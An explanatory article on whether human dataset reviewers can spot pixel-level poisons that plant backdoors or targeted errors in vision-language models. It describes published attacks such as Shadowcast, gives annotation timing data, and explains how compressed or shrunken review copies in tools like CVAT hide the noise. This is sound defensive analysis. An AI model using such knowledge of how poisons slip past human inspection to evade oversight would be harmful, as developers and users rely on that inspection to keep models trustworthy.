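# What human reviewers of large image datasets can realistically inspect

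## What is a pixel-level poison, and where would a human reviewer meet one?

Human reviewers of an image dataset look at its images and the attached text before or after a developer trains an AI model on the data. They remove illegal or offensive pictures, correct wrong labels and check one another's work. They could plausibly also notice crude tampering, such as a photograph of a dog captioned "cat". It is much less clear that they would notice pixel-level poisons, although developers often assume that reviewers would notice tampering. Pixel-level poisons are images in which somebody has changed the pixel values slightly, leaving the visible subject as it was, so that a model trained on them will misbehave.

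### How a vision-language model learns from images

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about it. Developers usually train one in stages, on datasets of very different sizes.

Training a vision-language model begins with a web-scale dataset: hundreds of millions or billions of images that software has gathered from web pages, each with the text that stood beside it. An image encoder turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for the words. The two networks are trained together. If training takes 1,000 pairs at a time, there are a million possible combinations of picture and text, of which 1,000 are right. Training adjusts both networks so that the right combinations get similar lists of numbers and the other 999,000 get dissimilar ones. Researchers call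 this contrastive learning, and *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) traces its use in vision-language models to two early systems, CLIP and ALIGN. The text beside a picture can serve as its label because, for example, the word "dog" appears beside a great many pictures of dogs.

Next, developers join the image encoder to a language model and train the combination on an instruction-tuning dataset, which teaches the model to follow requests using thousands to millions of images with questions and answers. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers typically freeze the image encoder at this point and adjust only the parts downstream of it. It adds that these datasets tend to be of much higher quality than the uncurated web data. Some are small enough for one person to open every file, such as the 3,500 pictures with detailed descriptions used in *Shadowcast*.

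Some developers add a round of training on preferences. Each example has an image, a question and two answers, one marked as better, and training pushes the model towards answers like the better one. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) built a dataset of 12,283 preference pairs over 5,392 different images.

### What counts as a poison

Data poisoning means putting altered or misleading examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. Looking at images can help only against data poisoning. Some poisons create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular signal, the trigger,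 and then gives the attacker's answer. Others need no trigger and make the model go wrong on ordinary, unaltered pictures of a chosen subject.

A clean-label poison is one whose label or caption correctly describes what a person sees in the image. Fendley and colleagues' definition requires each altered example to carry a correct label "as judged by a human labeler". A dirty-label poison has a label that does not fit the image, and Xu and colleagues expect people to find those more easily. According to *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, software that searches for wrong labels is also less effective against clean-label poisons, though clean-label backdoors tend to be weaker than dirty-label ones.

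Researchers disagree about what counts as a clean-label attack. Guo and colleagues class the Shadowcast attack as dirty-label because its attacker supplies new text with each picture and could not poison an existing image-text pair by changing the image alone. Xu and colleagues, who designed Shadowcast, call it clean-label because the text matches the picture. The second usage is the one that matters for a reviewer, who sees a picture with a fitting caption but not where the caption came from.

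The perturbation budget is the largest change that the attacker allows to any pixel value. A digital colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, and each runs from 0 to 255. Attack papers write the budget as a fraction of that range. A common choice is 8/255, or about 3%, which both Xu and colleagues and Jian and Yang use. Under this budget, the attacker may change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 may become anything from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0.

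The budget limits how much each value can change, but not how many values change. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values, and the attacker may change all of them. In practice the changes use much of the budget. Jian and Yang report a typical (root mean square) difference between altered and original images of about 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly five steps out of 255, where the limit is eight.

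After pixel-level changes, a picture can look like one thing to a person while the model's image encoder turns it into a list of numbers close to that of something quite different. The rest of the model receives only those numbers, not the visible subject that the person goes by.

### Where a person might see the image

A reviewer could first meet a poisoned image when the data is collected. Xu and colleagues point out that developers commonly get training data by crawling the web or by crowdsourcing. When developers crawl the web, a program fetches the files, and no person has to look at them. Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset on a public repository and waits for downloads. Jian and Yang assume that the attacker contributes examples to a preference dataset that draws on several sources.

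When people do pick images by hand, they generally check for quality and relevance. Xu and colleagues, for example, collected over 500 pictures per subject from an image search and manually kept roughly 400 that were sharp enough and on topic. A pixel-level poison would meet both criteria.

Annotation comes next. People attach labels, boxes, captions or preferences to images, but software now does a good part of this work, so an annotation doesn't prove that a person has seen the image. Xu and colleagues had one model caption the pictures and another rewrite the captions. Jian and Yang produced 5,172 of their 12,283 clean preference pairs, about 42%, by having one model write five answers to each image and a second model choose the best and the worst. These are research teams preparing experiments, and a commercial dataset may involve more human labour.

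After annotation, a second person does quality control by checking some of the finished work, usually to see whether the annotator followed the instructions. Later, the developer or an outside researcher may carry out a dataset audit, which examines an existing dataset for errors, harmful content or tampering, usually by checking a sample. At all of these stages, the person sees a review copy, the version of the image that the tool displays, which is often smaller or more compressed than the stored file.

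The last occasion is debugging, after a model has misbehaved. The engineer is now suspicious, but a clean-label poison makes it easy to search the wrong pictures. Suppose users complain that a model identifies Donald Trump as Joe Biden, a case Xu and colleagues tested. The engineer would look for wrong captions among the training pictures of Trump, but the poisoned pictures show Biden and their captions correctly name him. General test scores would not have revealed the problem earlier either. Jian and Yang tested a victim model on VizWiz, a benchmark of questions blind people asked about their own photographs. In one experiment, its score was 37.9 with no poison and 37.6 with 5% of the preference data poisoned.

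### The claim that poisons escape inspection

Attack papers commonly describe their poisons as ones a human reviewer would miss. Xu and colleagues call theirs "undetectable by human inspection" in the introduction, but only difficult to detect that way in an appendix. They contrast this with the poisoning of text-only language models, where a person can find the bad examples by reading them. Jian and Yang likewise write that human annotators would have difficulty noticing their altered images. If these claims are right, human review gives a developer no protection against this kind of tampering. When the dataset is small, a few dozen poisons can be enough to change a model's behaviour.

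To test it, an experimenter would show people a mixture of altered and unaltered images and measure two rates. The detection rate is the share of altered images that people flag as altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered images that they flag as altered. Both are needed because a person who flags every image has a perfect detection rate but does not help find the poisoned ones. Applying the result to a real dataset also requires the prevalence, which is the share of its images that are poisoned.

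The Shadowcast paper gives the prevalence of poisons, which Xu and colleagues set in each experiment, but no detection rate or false-alarm rate. They made between 200 and 300 poisons for each of four tasks. To show that the poisons are hard to see, they printed eight beside the clean originals and judged them almost indistinguishable. Readers can compare these pairs themselves, but Xu and colleagues chose the examples, and speckle that would be plain at full size may vanish in a small printed picture. The paper's human evaluation, with 11 participants, did not test stealth. Participants rated the answers of clean and poisoned models on whether they promoted the attacker's idea, how coherent they were, and how well they fitted the picture in question. Those pictures were unaltered test images, and the survey did not ask anyone to look for tampering.

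Two years later, Jian and Yang report more numbers but still no test on people. They give four measures of how far each altered image is from its original. Two of them, RMSE and PSNR, express the same average pixel difference on different scales. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, with 1 for identical images, and the altered images scored between 0.87 and 0.90. LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two images, with lower scores for closer matches, and the altered images scored between 0.15 and 0.24. Jian and Yang also show example pictures and have an AI model, GPT-6-luna, judge whether the altered image keeps the meaning of the original. That check shows that a blue car still looks like a blue car, but a reviewer could agree and still notice that the sky behind it is grainy. The only human evaluators were Jian and Yang, who rated the model's answers.

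Similarity scores have a more general weakness as evidence about reviewers. They measure the distance between two files, but a reviewer has only one. The reviewer can judge whether that picture looks wrong, which may not track its distance from an original they have never seen. Guo and colleagues show how much the two can differ. Their method redraws part of the picture instead of adding faint noise to all of it, so it falls outside the usual meaning of a pixel-level poison. By their own figures, the results differ from the originals by some 16 to 19 steps out of 255 on average, three times as much as Jian and Yang's, and SSIM drops to about 0.71. Guo and colleagues nonetheless consider their images the more natural-looking, and say they report SSIM only for reference. They rely on example pictures to show the naturalness.

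Attackers also dispute their rivals' claims that the poisons are imperceptible. Guo and colleagues say that earlier clean-label methods leave visible noise in background regions, even under strict limits on pixel changes, and their example images include Shadowcast. Each team has a reason to find its rivals' poisons conspicuous, so this is weaker evidence than a neutral party's judgment would be. The comparison may also be unfair. Guo and colleagues set what they call the perturbation rate of the competing methods to 0.1. If that is a budget on a scale from 0 to 1, it allows changes of about 25 steps out of 255, three times what Xu and colleagues allowed themselves, and visible noise would be expected.

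Fendley and colleagues found that researchers use "stealthy" for several different properties: that a poison is hard to detect, that the attacker alters only a small fraction of the data, that the labels are correct, or that the poisoned model still performs well on ordinary inputs. A poison can be called stealthy for any of the last three reasons without anyone having looked at an image. Their review covered attacks on language models, but the terms came from work on image classifiers, and papers on vision-language models use them just as loosely.

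It is feasible to test whether people can spot poisoned images, and the attack paper *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) did so. Its 20 participants were told what such tampering tends to look like, then tried to pick the one poisoned image out of five. They did no better than guessing. The images were meant for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, so the result does not transfer directly to poisons aimed at vision-language models. Still, neither Jian and Yang nor Guo and colleagues provide this kind of evidence. Three papers are too few to say how common such tests are in the field.

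## How many seconds does a reviewer spend on an image?

People usually answer a simple question about what an image shows in one to four seconds. Some tasks take half a minute or more, mostly because the worker has to search a list, place icons or draw. None of these tasks involves checking whether somebody has altered the pixels, so a reviewer would have to notice a pixel-level poison in whatever time the task leaves.

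### Grids and single images

*Neglected Free Lunch* (Han, Choe and colleagues, 2023) describes two standard interfaces for labelling images. In a browsing interface, the worker sees the name of one category above a grid of candidate images and clicks on those that fit. ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled images, used this kind of interface. In a tagging interface, the worker sees one image at a time and marks everything in it that belongs to a list of categories. COCO, a set of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes, used a tagging interface described in *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014). Grids are efficient for large batches where precision matters less, while single images suit careful labelling.

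Han and colleagues rebuilt both interfaces to record how workers move and click the mouse while they label. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for a fixed fee per task. In the ImageNet version, a worker read a short description of a category, such as "French bulldog", and saw 48 photographs, some from ImageNet and the rest new candidates from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The worker clicked on every French bulldog and submitted the page. Each task had ten pages, so a worker looked through 480 photographs for $1.50.

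The paper gives two figures for how long this took, one more than twice the other. In a pilot study that compared two versions of the instructions, a page took 2.02 minutes with one and 2.09 minutes with the other, or about 2.5 and 2.6 seconds an image. A table of annotation costs, however, puts ImageNet labelling at 1.13 seconds an image. Han and colleagues do not explain the lower figure, but it matches the main run, in which the median task took 9.0 minutes for 480 images, or 1.125 seconds an image. The COCO figure in the same table, 36.3 seconds an image, likewise matches the median COCO task of 12.1 minutes for 20 images.

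The gap between the pilot and the main run is harder to explain. At the pilot's pace, a task would have taken about 20 minutes. If the pilot figures are means, a few workers who left a page open while doing something else could have raised them a lot, and Han and colleagues describe their whole-task timings as noisy. Workers may also have sped up with practice. For a typical worker, 1.13 seconds is the better estimate because it is based on more than 14,000 completed tasks.

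Both figures are averages that include reading the description, moving the mouse and clicking, so the average time spent looking at each photograph was even shorter. Nobody tracked the workers' eyes, but the mouse records suggest that they skipped few pictures altogether, since 99.3% of the ImageNet training images had some mouse activity. However, a cursor can also cross a picture on its way to another, so mouse activity doesn't prove that a worker looked at the picture.

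Showing images one at a time does not slow people down much if the question is simple. *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2016) reports times for workers who answered yes-or-no questions about one image after another at their own speed. They took 1.5 seconds to decide whether a picture showed a dog, 1.7 seconds for a person riding a motorcycle and 1.9 seconds for people eating breakfast.

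### Tasks that take longer

COCO's workers had much more to do for each image. The categories came in eleven groups, such as animals, and each worker went through the groups one by one. If the image contained any animal, the worker dragged an icon for each kind onto one example of it. Eight workers labeled every image this way, and Lin and colleagues report about 20,000 worker hours in all, or roughly 27 seconds per worker per image. Workers then marked every individual object in the categories found, which took about 10,000 more hours. They could use a magnifying glass to find small objects.

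In the replication by Han and colleagues, where a single worker labelled each image, workers marked only 61.9% of the categories present, even though they were looking for them. They missed beds and dining tables surprisingly often, given how large these are in the pictures. Han and colleagues suspect that people treat such furniture as background, though some workers may have stopped early. Workers who can overlook a dining table in 36 seconds are unlikely to examine details such as the texture of a wall.

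Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2016) asked workers to count the prominent objects in a picture, choosing between 0, 1, 2, 3 and "4 or more". Each task showed five to ten images at once and allowed two minutes, and workers averaged about four seconds an image. To test whether workers needed that long, the researchers showed 1,000 of the images to three people for half a second each. On average, the three gave the same answer as the earlier workers for 91% of the images. Agreement was lowest, at 78%, for images with four or more objects, and the three people reported no prominent object in about 13% of these. Some other disagreements arose because objects near the centre stand out more in a short look. The content of most pictures was therefore clear almost at once, and workers probably spent much of the four seconds deciding and clicking.

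Drawing a box around an object takes longer. The figures usually quoted for ImageNet, 25.5 seconds to draw a box and 9.0 seconds to check someone else's, come from a 2012 workshop paper by Su, Deng and Fei-Fei, *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection*. Because drawing is so much slower than answering a multiple-choice question, they concluded that it is cheaper to have a second person check each box than to have several people draw it and compare the results. Other published times for an accurate box range from 7 to 42 seconds. Tracing an object's exact outline takes even longer. Lin and colleagues needed over 22 hours for every 1,000 outlines, or about 79 seconds each. A worker tracing an outline looks closely at pixels, but mainly along the edge of one object.

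Workers rating preferences spend part of their time reading the question and both answers, so a long time per item does not necessarily mean a long look at the image.

### People who check existing labels

Checking an existing label is faster than making a new one. In one experiment on PASCAL VOC 2007, an older photo dataset, people only accepted or rejected boxes that software proposed, and total annotation time fell by a factor of six to nine.

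*Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent timings from a study of 187 people who labelled hurricane and other disaster damage in aerial photographs. Of these, 179 were volunteer school pupils and eight were students on the research team. The organisers cut each photograph into square tiles and overlaid building outlines from an existing dataset. Annotators chose a damage level for each outlined building. After a seven-minute lesson and about 45 minutes with organisers on hand to help, they worked without supervision.

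Annotators spent a median of 2 seconds on a drone tile (2,048 by 2,048 pixels), 4 seconds on a tile from a crewed aircraft and 8 seconds on a satellite tile. The differences mostly reflect how many buildings a tile contained. The median time per building outline was 2.0 seconds for drone tiles, 1.29 for crewed aircraft and 1.66 for satellites. These times are rough because the labelling software recorded only whole seconds.

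A single reviewer then approved, edited or rejected each tile, and a committee made the final decision. The committee still changed 6.85% of the drone labels, 14.05% of the crewed-aircraft labels and 20.86% of the satellite labels that had passed the reviewer. For the aircraft and satellite images, most of these changes were to labels that the reviewer had left unchanged. When the reviewer did change a label, the committee usually agreed. Manzini and colleagues point out that the committee's decisions are not verified truth, but the pattern suggests that a lone reviewer errs mainly by approving too readily. A reviewer checking whether labels fit their images would be right to approve a clean-label poison, because its label does fit.

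Times per image, from the fastest task to the slowest, are roughly as follows:

| Task | Year of source | Time per worker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no category question, rapid slideshow | 2016 | 0.1 s per image | Krishna and colleagues |
| Picking one category from a grid | 2023 | 1.13 s per image in the main run; about 2.5 s in a pilot | Han and colleagues |
| Yes-or-no category question, own speed | 2016 | 1.7 s per image | Krishna and colleagues |
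| Judging damage in aerial photographs | 2026 | 2, 4 or 8 s per tile; 1.3 to 2.0 s per building outline | Manzini and colleagues |
| Counting prominent objects | 2016 | about 4 s per image | Zhang and colleagues |
| Checking a box | 2012 | 9.0 s per box | Su and colleagues |
| Drawing a box | 2012 | 25.5 s per box | Su and colleagues |
| Marking all COCO categories, original | 2014 | about 27 s per image (from total hours) | Lin and colleagues |
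| Marking all COCO categories, replication | 2023 | 36.3 s per image | Han and colleagues |
| Tracing an object's outline | 2014 | about 79 s per object | Lin and colleagues |

The rows come from different workers, tools and decades, and some are medians while others are averages, so small differences between them mean little.

### The rapid slideshow

The 0.1 seconds in the table comes from an attempt to make labelling much faster by letting workers make mistakes. Krishna and colleagues regarded the usual 1.7 seconds as slow. They said workers lose pay for errors and so examine even easy images in case there is a catch.

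They replaced this with a slideshow that ran at ten images a second. Workers pressed the space bar when they saw a target, such as a dog. The instructions warned that nobody could catch every one. The image on screen at the keypress is not the one that prompted it, because people take 378 milliseconds on average to react, and by then three more images have appeared.

To work out which images the workers meant, the researchers first measured the typical delay before a keypress, and how much it varied, on images whose answers they already knew. They then spread the credit for each keypress along a bell curve over the images shown around 400 milliseconds earlier. Five workers saw the same images in different random orders, so a picture of a dog had different neighbours each time. When the researchers added up the credit, the dog picture had some from most of the workers, while each neighbour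 had little. Images whose total credit was above a chosen threshold got the label.

The researchers compared the slideshow with the ordinary method on 10,000 images, which included 500 examples of each concept. The ordinary method used three workers at 1.7 seconds each, or 5.1 seconds per image. The slideshow used five workers at 0.1 seconds each, or half a second per image, about a tenth of the time. Under both methods, 97% of the labels applied were correct. The slideshow found 81% of the true examples, compared with 96% for the ordinary method. With ten workers per image, the slideshow also found 96% and was still about five times as fast.

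This correction can't recover signs of tampering. It uses Bayes' rule, which starts from a prior probability that an image shows a dog and raises it if the recorded keypresses are likelier for a dog than for something else. That works because workers press the bar for dogs. But a poisoned picture of a dog still looks like a dog, so workers press for it as often as they do for a clean one. The keypresses therefore leave the probability that the picture is a poison at the prevalence of poisons in the set, and adding more workers doesn't change that.

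Asking workers to press a key when they notice tampering would produce some reports, but combining the workers' answers could then discard them. Suppose that each worker has a 5% chance of noticing a particular poison, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five notices is about 23%, but the chance that at least two do is only about 2%. Requiring agreement protects category labels from stray keypresses, but it would discard most of the few tampering reports. COCO's category stage used a rule better suited to rare observations. It counted a category as present if any one of eight workers marked it, and later stages removed the mistakes. However, COCO's workers could report only object categories, so they had no way to report tampering.

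Krishna and colleagues also found that speed lowers accuracy far more on some questions than on others. At ten images a second, workers caught 94% of the pictures with a dog when asked to press for those, but only 31% of the pictures without one when asked to press for those instead. To reach 90% on the second task, the researchers had to slow the slideshow to half a second an image. They explain that a viewer can notice a dog at once but must scan the whole image to be sure there is none, and they say their method "performs poorly for anomaly detection tasks". They did not test altered images, but looking for faint noise anywhere in a picture is probably more like checking that there is no dog.

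### How pay and repetition set the pace

A fixed fee gives workers a reason to hurry. In the ImageNet replication, a worker who finished the 480 images in the median nine minutes earned 10 dollars an hour. At the pilot's pace, the same fee comes to about 4.40 dollars an hour, below the US federal minimum wage of 7.25 dollars. A careful worker who spent five seconds on each image would have earned 2.25 dollars an hour. The other studies used similar fees. Krishna and colleagues paid 17 cents per 100 images and aimed for 6 dollars an hour. Zhang and colleagues paid one or two cents for five to ten images, so at four seconds an image their workers earned at most about 3.60 dollars an hour.

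Rules for refusing payment discourage rushing, but only on what the employer checks. Han and colleagues rejected an ImageNet task if the worker found fewer than a third of the known ImageNet pictures, selected fewer than 30 of the 480 pictures, or left more than one page undone. They rejected 1,145 of 14,681 tasks, or 7.8%. Such rules catch people who click at random or give up, but a worker who labelled the dogs correctly and noticed none of the poisons would still receive full pay.

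Fees per image only partly explain these short viewing times. The pupils in the aerial study received guest lectures and credit for community service instead of a fee per image, and they still spent two seconds or less on a typical building. People seem to stop looking once they can answer the question, and most questions about content can be answered quickly.

The employer also decides how many people see each image. ImageNet showed each one to ten workers. Han and colleagues could afford only one, because ten would have raised the cost from $24,000 to $240,000. For a given budget, an employer can buy many short looks or a few long ones, and for category labels the slideshow results favour many short ones. Ten looks of 1.13 seconds add up to more than eleven seconds per image, but they don't replace one person looking for eleven seconds, because each of the ten starts again with the main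 subject, answers the question and moves on.

Some systems also reduce the number of workers who see each image. *Lean Crowdsourcing* (2017) describes one in which software estimates each worker's skill and decides after each round of answers which images need another opinion. For yes-or-no labels, it needed an average of 1.37 workers per image. Such a system would probably accept the label of a clean-label poison with an obvious subject after one worker's answer. The system also learns to recognise images as it goes. If the poison fooled this component as well, the component's prediction could conflict with the worker's answer and bring in extra workers. They would most likely label the visible subject, and the poison would stay in the dataset with its correct label.

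## What does the review tool put on the screen?

The image a reviewer looks at for a second or two can differ a good deal from the stored file. A server may compress the image before sending it, the page may shrink it to fit a window or grid, and the reviewer then sees it at a certain size and distance. Each step can remove fine detail, which may contain much of a pixel-level poison.

### Compressed copies in CVAT

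According to its *Workspace* manual, CVAT, an open-source program for annotating images and video, shows annotators compressed images but uses the originals for dataset export and automatic annotation. The developer therefore trains on images that the reviewer has seen only in compressed form.

CVAT uses smaller files to reduce network traffic and load images faster. It sends images to the annotator's computer in packets, and the manual recommends 36 images per packet for pictures up to 1080p but only one to four for those larger than 4K. At two seconds an image, a worker finishes a packet of 36 in a little over a minute, so slow loading would soon hold up the work.

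The task creator sets the quality of the copies, from 5 (highly compressed) to 100 (described as not compressed). CVAT's *DataRequest class reference* lists this number as required for image tasks. The default is 70 in a copy of CVAT's command-line reference hosted by the documentation company Mintlify. Programs that feed images into CVAT use similar values. MONAI Label, a tool for medical images, sets 70 in its source code, and Voxel51's *CVAT Integration* gives 75 for FiftyOne, the company's program for browsing datasets and finding model errors. CVAT's manual advises changing the setting only when small objects are hard to see, so a task creator who follows it will leave the default in place for pictures of large, obvious subjects, whatever else their pixels contain.

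In 2021, at least, CVAT had no setting that let annotators view original images instead of compressed copies. Lightrun's *Allow task to request data using quality=original* reproduces a discussion in which a user with five-megapixel images asked for one, after trying every combination of settings without getting the annotation page to load originals. The user wanted to reduce delay. On a local server, most of the wait was for CVAT to prepare compressed packets, while a manual request for the original came back almost at once. A CVAT developer suggested preparing all the copies in advance, but the user had more than a terabyte of images and could not do that, so they edited CVAT's code instead.

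An engineer with command-line access can get the originals more easily. According to the Mintlify copy, the command for downloading chosen images from a task fetches original quality by default. CVAT's *Command line interface (CLI)* also shows how to download the compressed versions, which would show an engineer roughly what the annotators saw.

Automatic annotation runs on the original images, so the model can process different pixels from those the annotator sees. If a poison misleads the annotating model, the annotator sees a wrong label and will probably correct it like any other model mistake. But a poison that misleads one image encoder may not mislead the annotating model, in which case no wrong label appears.

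### Other tools

FiftyOne shows a dataset as a grid of images. Voxel51 explains how to speed up the grid with thumbnails, which are 32 pixels high in its example. Clicking on an image opens an expanded view, which can still show the stored file because the example changes only the grid. There, the reviewer can zoom with the scroll wheel and drag to move around. A reviewer who scrolls through the grid without clicking sees only these thumbnails.

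FiftyOne can also send images to CVAT. In Voxel51's worked example, an engineer finds the image with the most confident model errors and sends it to CVAT so that someone can correct its labels. An engineer debugging a poisoned model might well do the same. By default, the person correcting the labels would get a quality-75 copy of the suspect image.

Users of two commercial platforms have noticed that an image looked worse on screen than in the file they uploaded. In *upload image*, a thread on Roboflow's forum, Lila_Tellier asked why a JPEG of about 37 megabytes looked blurred or partly black in the annotation view. Someone replied that Roboflow downscales very large images, but asked for more details before naming a cause. In *Low resolution issue*, a thread on Labelbox's forum, a user wrote that an image of 800 by 1,600 pixels looked much worse than the original when zoomed in, and asked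 how to turn the reduction off. The user was asked to open a support ticket, and the thread doesn't give a cause. These two complaints don't show how either platform normally behaves. Both users had uploaded the files themselves and knew what to expect, but a hired annotator sees only the review copy and would probably mistake its flaws for flaws in the photograph.

According to *Export a Dataset Version*, Roboflow also compresses the images it exports for training and offers a separate way to retrieve the originals. A model trained on the compressed export may learn from images no better than the ones the reviewer saw.

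Software for other kinds of review works the same way as CVAT. ABBYY's *Creating a project* describes a program that captures data from scanned documents and stores each page as an original, smaller copies in colour and in black and white, and a thumbnail. Operators see the black-and-white copy, while the program reads and exports the original.

### What shrinking does to fine noise

Suppose that a photograph 4,000 pixels wide appears in a panel 1,000 pixels wide. Each screen pixel now has to stand for a block of 4 by 4 stored pixels, and a common approach is to average the 16 values. Suppose also that somebody has added random noise to the brightness of every pixel, independently, with a standard deviation of 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The standard deviation measures the typical size of the changes. Averaging independent values divides it by the square root of how many there are:

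8 / √16 = 2

When the tool averages neighbouring pixels, the noise falls to a quarter of its original strength. The dog in the photograph hardly changes, because nearby pixels mostly have similar values, so their average is close to each of them.

Noise of 8 is stronger than a budget of 8/255 allows. Noise of about five steps, as in Jian and Yang's images, would fall to 1.25.

Shrinking a picture by some factor in each direction divides independent noise by that factor. If a picture 336 pixels high has five steps of noise, showing it at 200 pixels in a grid leaves three, and showing it as a 32-pixel thumbnail leaves about half a step. Because screens show only whole steps, most pixels in that thumbnail would exactly match those of a clean one. Large pictures need shrinking even when shown one at a time. The 2,048-pixel drone tiles in Manzini and colleagues' study, for example, would have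 to shrink by nearly half to fit on a screen 1,080 pixels high.

### What JPEG compression removes

A JPEG encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites the brightness of each block as a weighted mixture of 64 fixed patterns, which run from a flat tone through broad waves to something like a fine checkerboard. To save space, it divides each pattern's weight by a number called the step and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies that whole number by the step. With a step of 59, a weight can come back only as 0, 59, 118 and so on, or the negatives of these, and any weight between −29.5 and 29.5 comes back as zero.

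The JPEG standard includes a sample table of 64 step sizes for brightness, which many encoders scale according to the quality setting. At quality 70, they multiply the table by 0.6, which gives a step of 10 for the flat pattern, 7 for the broadest waves and 59 for the finest pattern. The steps are larger for fine detail because people see it less well.

Independent brightness noise with a standard deviation of 8 shifts the weight of each of the 64 patterns by a random amount, also with a standard deviation of 8. In a smooth area, such as clear sky, the original weights of the wavy patterns are close to zero, so the weights the encoder computes for them are almost entirely noise. At quality 70, noise in the finest pattern has to exceed 29.5 to survive, which happens in about one block in 4,400. Noise in the broadest waves only has to exceed 3.5, which happens about two times in three.

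The following table gives the same calculation for several quality settings, assuming that the tool hands its quality number to an encoder that uses the standard table:

| Quality | Step for the flat pattern | Step for the broadest horizontal wave | Step for the finest pattern | Blocks where noise of 8 survives in the finest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 7 | 59 | 0.02% |
| 75 | 8 | 6 | 50 | 0.2% |
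| 95 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95% |

At CVAT's usual settings, then, the finest noise in smooth areas almost always disappears. At 95 or 100, much of it gets through.

Quality 70 does not hide the noise completely. Of the 63 wavy patterns in a block, about 11 keep a nonzero weight, and these are mostly coarse ones. Rounding also makes some of them stronger. With a step of 16, for instance, a weight of 9 becomes 16. Overall, noise of 8 in a smooth area falls only to about 6, and noise of 5 to a little over 3. Fine grain turns into faint blotches, which a reviewer might see. But ordinary JPEG compression also leaves blotches in flat areas, so few people would find them suspicious.

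Less colour noise survives compression. When the red, green and blue values of a pixel change independently, the changes partly cancel in its brightness, so noise of 8 in each becomes about 5.3 in brightness. The rest is colour speckle. Many encoders store colour at half the resolution in each direction and round it coarsely, which at quality 70 removes nearly all speckle of that strength from smooth areas.

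Compressing a picture before shrinking it hides brightness noise no better than shrinking alone. Averaging 4 by 4 blocks of pixels reduces noise of 5 to 1.25, and compressing at quality 70 first leaves roughly 1.3. Both steps remove the fine part of the noise and leave most of the coarse part. The window size therefore matters more than the quality setting when a large photograph is shown in a small window, but compression is the main loss when a small picture is shown at full size.

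### Screen, distance and zoom

Even when no data is lost, reviewers may miss the finest detail. Whether they see a pattern depends partly on how many times it repeats within one degree of the field of view, which is about the width of a fingertip at arm's length. People see faint patterns best at roughly two to five repeats per degree. Finer patterns need increasingly high contrast, and at around 30 repeats per degree a person with normal eyesight can no longer see them.

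On a 24-inch monitor with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, seen from 60 centimetres, one degree covers about 38 pixels. The finest pattern, with alternating light and dark pixels, repeats 19 times per degree. People can still see a pattern that fine, but it is well past the range where the eye is most sensitive. On a 27-inch 4K monitor, one degree covers about 67 pixels and the pattern repeats about 33 times, which is too fine for most people to see. But browsers often enlarge pictures on such screens to keep them a comfortable size, which makes the pattern visible again.

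On any screen, zooming in makes fine detail easier to see but shows less of the picture at once. Enlarging the picture four times in width and height on the 24-inch monitor brings the finest pattern down to about five repeats per degree, close to what the eye sees best. If the whole picture filled the window before, only a sixteenth of it is visible after zooming. Inspecting all of it then takes 16 views, or 16 seconds at one second each, which is about 14 times as long as Han and colleagues' workers spent on an image in their main run. People usually zoom for a reason connected with the task, such as finding small objects.

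Zooming into a compressed copy enlarges the compression artifacts but doesn't restore the fine detail that the encoder rounded to zero. For example, a reviewer looking at a quality-70 copy at four times its size sees the 8 by 8 blocks and their blotches more clearly, but no more of the original detail.

Label Studio, an open-source annotation program, can add brightness and contrast controls to the image panel. Doubling the contrast doubles the noise along with everything else, which could make faint grain visible in flat areas. But the controls are meant for dark or washed-out photographs, and annotators would have little reason to use them on a clear picture of a dog.

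### Where the arithmetic stops applying

An attacker chooses a poison's changes to affect a model, and neighbouring pixels may change together, unlike in independent noise. If all 16 pixels in a block become five steps brighter, their average does too, so shrinking the image does not reduce the change. The calculations above therefore show how much a review copy could hide, but more of a real poison's visible traces may remain.

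The method of shrinking also matters. Some fast methods keep one pixel from each block and drop the rest, which leaves the noise as strong as before. Some images have been altered to show a different subject when software resizes them, so a person looking at the full-size file sees a different subject from the one in the small version a model receives.

Many images are small enough to display without shrinking. An image stored at a model's input size, such as 336 by 336 pixels, fits easily in a browser window. A reviewer who opens it on its own sees every pixel, apart from compression losses, and may see it enlarged. Images this small are more likely in an instruction-tuning dataset whose images have already been resized than in a folder of original photographs.

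Training pipelines also process images. Web-scale datasets usually circulate as lists of web addresses, and developers download the pictures themselves. Romain Beaumont's img2dataset, a popular open-source program for this, by default shrinks each picture to fit a square of 256 by 256 pixels and saves it as a JPEG at quality 95. The training program then typically crops and resizes it again. If a poisoned picture was large on its original web page, shrinking it weakens the poison by the same arithmetic that hides noise from a reviewer, and the attack may fail. An attacker could allow for this, so developers can't rely on shrinking as a defense.

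A reviewer who opens files that img2dataset has already processed sees the same images that the training program will read, and they are small enough to show at full size. Someone who views those images on their original web pages, or as thumbnails, sees different versions. If both the review copy and the copy that reaches the model have lost the noise, the reviewer misses nothing of consequence. The reviewer can miss something when the review copy has lost more than the training copy, which is possible in CVAT because it shows people compressed images and exports the originals.

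### Greyscale and blurred displays

Some employers deliberately lower the quality of the images that reviewers see. Content moderators, who check pictures that users upload to online platforms, see violence and abuse all day, and researchers have tested whether a less vivid display would reduce their distress.

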